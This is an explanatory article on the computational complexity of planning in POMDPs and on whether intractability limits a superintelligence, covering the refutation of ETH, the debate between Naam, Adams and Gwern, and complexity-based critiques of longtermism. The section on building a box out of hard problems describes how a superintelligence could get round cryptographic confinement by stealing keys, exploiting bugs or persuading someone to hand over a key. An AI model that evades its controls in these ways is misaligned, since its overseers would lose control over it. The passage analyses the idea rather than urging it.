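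In complexity terms, though, the result separates approximate from exact planning. Exact planning is PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. Approximate planning for those POMDPs takes only quasipolynomial time, because they are 1/2-decodable. Exact planning could be that fast only if every problem in PSPACE had a quasipolynomial-time algorithm.

OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a special case, which Dobson and colleagues then generalized and simplified.

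These running times are measured against a full list of states, which can be exponentially longer than a compact description of the same problem.

### Planning by simulation

Practical planners often work without a list of states. A well-known early example is POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010. It needs only a simulator of the problem. Before each action, it draws possible states from the current belief and simulates many futures from them, concentrating on the actions that have done best so far.

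Silver and Veness used their Monte Carlo planning algorithm, POMCP, to play Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid, which has about 10¹⁸ states, and a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, which has about 10⁵⁶. The exact method of Kaelbling and colleagues handled problems with about 15 states.

POMCP has no efficient worst-case guarantee. Dobson and colleagues list it among the algorithms that lack either a subexponential bound on running time or a guarantee of accuracy. Its results show that a planner can play well in enormous POMDPs, but not how close its play is to optimal.

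### After the refutation of ETH

Golowich and colleagues also argued that their quasipolynomial running time was close to the best possible. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether a logical formula with three-part clauses can be satisfied. Dobson and colleagues applied the same lower bound to decodable POMDPs.

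ETH turned out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a simpler, 18-page proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The lower bound for planning therefore no longer follows, so it is again an open question whether a polynomial-time approximate planner exists for observable POMDPs.

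Weaker bounds still hold because the construction behind the old one is still valid. It tests the agent on a random clause many times, with a sensor that shows the full state with probability γ at each step. Occasionally the sensor shows nothing useful for a whole test, so the agent must set the variables blindly. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent then fails with probability at least 1/m, so over enough tests it is likely to fail at least once. The resulting POMDP has size roughly n⁷ · e^(2√(γn)).

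For a fixed γ, a polynomial-time planner would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(c√n) for some constant c. If 3-SAT takes longer than that, no such planner exists. The bound in Anthropic's title would fit both 2^(n/log n), which is slower than 2^(c√n), and 2^(√n), which is not, so it does not settle whether 3-SAT takes longer. The assumption that it does is weaker than ETH, but it also deserves less confidence now that ETH has failed.

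Another bound assumes only P ≠ NP. If the sensor may get worse as the problem grows, with γ = 1/n, the POMDP's size is only about n⁷, so a polynomial-time planner with an additive error of 0.1 would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The new 3-SAT algorithms have no practical effect on planning. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

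The refutation does not affect the results that exact planning is PSPACE-complete and approximation is PSPACE-hard, because neither proof uses ETH. An algorithm can run faster than exponential time and still be far slower than polynomial time.

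## The argument from intractability to limits on superintelligence

The 1987 theorem applies to every planner, so it seems to limit a superintelligence too. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Acting well in the world means solving POMDPs.
2. Solving POMDPs is intractable.
3. Intractability binds every computer, however intelligent.
4. A superintelligence could therefore plan only slightly better than people do, and would gain little by it.

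People who make this argument usually cite the theorem as one example among several, not as their main support. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen sets out a longer version of the argument in order to reject it. His examples of hard tasks include solving POMDPs, planning routes, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go.

### Naam and Adams

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made an early version of this argument in two blog posts, which Gwern quotes at length. Naam pointed out that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemists still struggle to simulate molecules, because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. He thought designing intelligence might be similar. He estimated that if the work grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could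 design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure can't be right because, as Gwern objects, the AI could simply copy itself, which gives a successor 100% as good as itself. Under the square law, the AI should do even better. Twice the work yields a product √2 times as good, and the team's product was the AI, so the AI should be able to build a successor about 41% better than itself.

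Naam's second post used a reader's spreadsheet in which growth levels off if difficulty rises faster than linearly. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, and every generation gets the same time and starts from scratch, intelligence goes 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, approaching 4. Gwern replies that growth levels off because resources are held fixed. Even with fixed resources, intelligence approaches four times the level of the human team.

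Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, begins from the complaint that numbers like these mean little without a definition of intelligence. In an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", while hardness has an exact meaning and applies to every possible program. He relies on NP-hardness, and his examples are finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, satisfying a logical formula and choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. He concludes that hard problems constrain a superintelligence on all sides, just as they constrain people, and that fear of superintelligence doesn't justify extreme measures such as bans on research.

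### Eight more steps

The best case for the argument comes from the cost of looking ahead. In the tiger problem, each extra step multiplies the number of histories by six, because there are three actions and two observations. If a planner examines every history, a million times more computing power lets it look

log(1,000,000) / log(6) ≈ 7.7

steps further ahead. Another factor of a million buys another 7.7 steps. With ten actions and ten observations, a million times more power buys only three.

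Finding a nearly optimal plan is also PSPACE-hard in the worst case, so approximation does not avoid the problem in general. In his survey *P ?= NP* (2017), Scott Aaronson suspects that people believe good enough solutions nearly always turn up in practice because their experience is biased, since nobody tries the searches that look hopeless. He also notes that the line between polynomial and exponential time matches practical experience fairly well, with exceptions on both sides.

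The premise that intractability applies to every computer is the safest of the three. Quantum computers may be an exception to the rule that all computers are roughly equivalent, but theorists conjecture that some NP problems are hard for quantum computers too.

A weakness of the lookahead calculation, though, is that it assumes brute force. Suppose a planner can search ten steps ahead at a factor of six per step, or about 60 million histories. A method that cut the factor to two would reach almost 26 steps with the same amount of computation, while the old method would reach fewer than 18 with a million times more hardware. If P ≠ PSPACE, the theorem rules out a method that is fast for every POMDP, but it doesn't establish how far a better method could lower the factor.

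In the tiger problem the factor disappears. The computation needed to plan over beliefs grows only with the square of the horizon, so a million times more computing power allows a horizon a thousand times longer.

### Which problems the world presents

The first two premises do not show that acting in the world is hard. Almost any task can be written as a POMDP, including adding two numbers, so a task can be a POMDP and still be easy. Someone would also have to show that acting in the world requires solving hard instances.

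Hard problems do sometimes arise in practice, such as recovering an encrypted file without its key. Adams says that they come up often enough in ordinary settings to limit what an AI can do, but he offers no measure of how often. Lusena and colleagues, who proved that approximation is hard, wrote that existing algorithms are both fast and close to optimal on many instances, but are not guaranteed to be so on all of them.

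An agent can also change the problem it faces. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker until someone puts lines or barcodes on the floor. With these markings, the robot always knows where it is. In POMDP terms, the markings reveal part of the hidden state. If they revealed all of it, the problem would become an MDP, which is easy to solve when the states are few enough to list.

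### Good enough answers

Adams's round-trip problem shows how little NP-hardness can matter when a near-optimal answer is good enough, as it would be for a delivery company. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

If P equaled NP and there were a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, a computer could quickly find any mathematical proof that was not too long. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in a passage Gwern quotes that people who work on computationally hard problems will never run out of work, because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. Aaronson had already called a similar inference a common misunderstanding in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*. He wrote that P ≠ NP does not mean computers can never replace human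 mathematicians. It suggests only that computers would have no general-purpose method for discovery, which people also lack.

In 2022 Lance Fortnow predicted that the world was heading for "Optiland", where people enjoy most of the benefits of P = NP while their codes stay secure, but he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted he had not imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He now thinks we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP, apart from breaking codes.

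This is strong evidence against inferring practical limits from NP-hardness, but weaker evidence about POMDPs. An AI can use a proof checker to find out at once whether it has succeeded, but an agent that can't observe the full state may never find out whether another plan would have worked better. People also keep records of how close traveling salesman tours come to the optimum on problems of realistic size, but nobody keeps such records for POMDP plans.

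### The advantage over people

The argument draws a conclusion about how a superintelligence compares with people, but the theorem only covers how planners compare with a perfect planner. Aaronson made this point about P ≠ NP in his survey. Any such limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as to computers. He wrote that to defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect rules of thumb that are better than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

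Gwern's figures on brains show how misleading it can be to count steps of lookahead. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. If computing power were proportional to neuron count and each extra step required six times as much computation, humans would see fewer than three steps further ahead than cats. That difference would have been a poor basis for predicting which species would become dominant, though neuron counts are a crude measure and humans also have language and several thousand years of written records.

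Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882. The standard rating formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

If we treat that as a 94% chance of winning each game, with no draws, the program would beat Carlsen in about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Chess differs from a POMDP because both players see the whole board. Also, a 94% chance is not a small edge. A player who wins 51% of games would win only about 52% of five-game matches, and would need about 10,000 games to have a 98% chance of coming out ahead. The value of a slight advantage in planning therefore depends on how often it can be used. A company that makes millions of similar decisions a year could gain much more from it than a general with one battle to fight.

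### Hidden information and limited computation

An agent in a POMDP can fall short of one that sees everything for two reasons. It lacks information, and it may fail to make the best use of the information it has. If V_see is the expected reward of a perfect planner that sees the state, V* the best possible without seeing it, and V_agent what the agent actually earns, then

V_see − V_agent = (V_see − V*) + (V* − V_agent)

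The first difference on the right is the information loss, and the second is the computation loss. The 1987 theorem concerns only the computation loss.

In the three-step tiger problem, the best possible total is 30 if the agent can see the tiger and 2.72 if it can't. An agent that only listens earns −3. Of its 33-point shortfall, 27.28 comes from lack of information and 5.72 from poor planning. A superintelligence with the same hearing could recover only the 5.72, however fast it computed. Perfect hearing would raise the best possible total from 2.72 to 8, because the agent could listen once and then open the right door.

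If a superintelligence has the same sensors and actions as people, its advantage over them can't exceed their computation loss. The tiger problem is easy enough that a person can know the best policy. That person has no computation loss, so a superintelligence would have no advantage over them. In a harder problem, people are more likely to fall short of the best policy, which leaves more room for a better planner. Intractability keeps the advantage small only when no feasible method does much better than people do, as with breaking a well-designed code. The theorem doesn't establish how common such problems are.

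Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be very powerful may have a stronger argument in information loss. If nobody has measured something that matters, thinking harder about the existing data may not reveal it. But this argument doesn't depend on complexity theory, and it weakens if the superintelligence can run experiments or build better sensors.

### Building a box out of hard problems

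Adams also suggests using hardness to confine AI, just as cryptographers design systems so that an attacker without the key has to solve a hard problem. He admits that he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety.

One obstacle is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A cryptographic system has to be hard to break nearly every time, so cryptographers need problems that are hard on average and a way to generate them together with their solutions. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that such problems exist. The POMDPs from the 1987 proof would be especially unsuitable for cryptography, because flipping coins can come close to the best result.

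For intractability to limit an AI, the AI would also have to be unable to go around the hard problem. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained secrets without breaking the mathematics behind encryption, such as intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. A superintelligence could look for similar workarounds, or persuade someone to hand over the key.

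Cryptography can still help in narrower ways. If a machine accepts only commands signed with a secret key, an AI without the key should be unable to forge a signed command, as long as the cryptography and its implementation are sound. This protects one machine from one kind of attack, which is much less than Adams hopes for.

### Ranking plans for the far future

David Kinney's *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* (2022) also uses complexity results to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority. Kinney argues that longtermists, who want to prevent possible catastrophes, should not spend money on impossible ones, so they need to know whether an event has any chance of happening. Answering that question is NP-hard in a belief network, which describes how the probability of each event depends on others. Kinney concludes that longtermism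 may be unable to guide action.

The hard problem here is deciding whether a probability is exactly zero, and few decisions depend on the difference between zero and one in a quintillion. Kinney makes two replies to the objection that an approximation would be enough. First, random simulation can efficiently estimate a probability before any evidence comes in, but no similarly efficient method works in general once the estimate must account for observations. Second, greater precision takes much more time. If an estimate with an error of 0.05 takes a minute, one with an error of 0.0001 takes about 174 days.

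These replies have some force for very small risks. But Kinney accepts that climate change is a real danger because well-tested models support that conclusion, and he doubts the case for AI catastrophe because he thinks it lacks such models. This disagreement is about evidence, so it would remain even if P equaled NP.

Other critics argue that even with a perfect model of the world, longtermists couldn't rank long-term interventions, including work on AI safety. Suppose the choice is between entering a POMDP with no last step and taking a safe option worth exactly r. A method that could always rank the two could also always tell whether the POMDP's best policy earns more than r. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no program can always do this.

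This step is valid, but the theorems behind the argument cover less than it needs:

- If later rewards count for less, a planner can approximate both values as closely as it likes. It will eventually find the better option unless the two are exactly equal, in which case the choice doesn't matter.
- Lusena and colleagues proved that approximation over an infinite horizon is NP-hard for policies that depend only on the current observation. People who keep records don't have to plan that way.
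- They also proved that no program can always approximate the best long-run average reward. Their proof uses an agent that never observes anything, and a long-run average ignores any finite period, even a million years of misery.

The argument is strongest against longtermists who give all future rewards equal weight and assume no end point. In that case, Madani, Hanks and Condon's result applies to approximate solutions as well as exact ones.

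One objection is that the world may be unstable only for a while, perhaps during the arrival of advanced AI, and then settle into a lasting state. Planning would then resemble a finite-horizon problem. Defenders of the argument reply that nobody knows when the unstable period will end, and that its end depends on what people do.

The objection works if the average length of the instability is limited under every policy. Suppose that limit is ten years. The chance that the instability lasts more than 1,000 years is then at most 1%, so a planner that ignores everything after that point misjudges a policy by at most 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The planner must also know how good each lasting state would be. If some policies could prolong the instability indefinitely, the calculation fails, which supports the defenders. Even with a limit, planning may be intractable,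 since finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-hard.

The argument also applies more widely than many critics of longtermism would like. Malaria nets save people who go on to have children, vote and invent things, and those effects also continue with no obvious end. If the lack of a general ranking method ruled out AI safety work, it would rule out malaria nets too.
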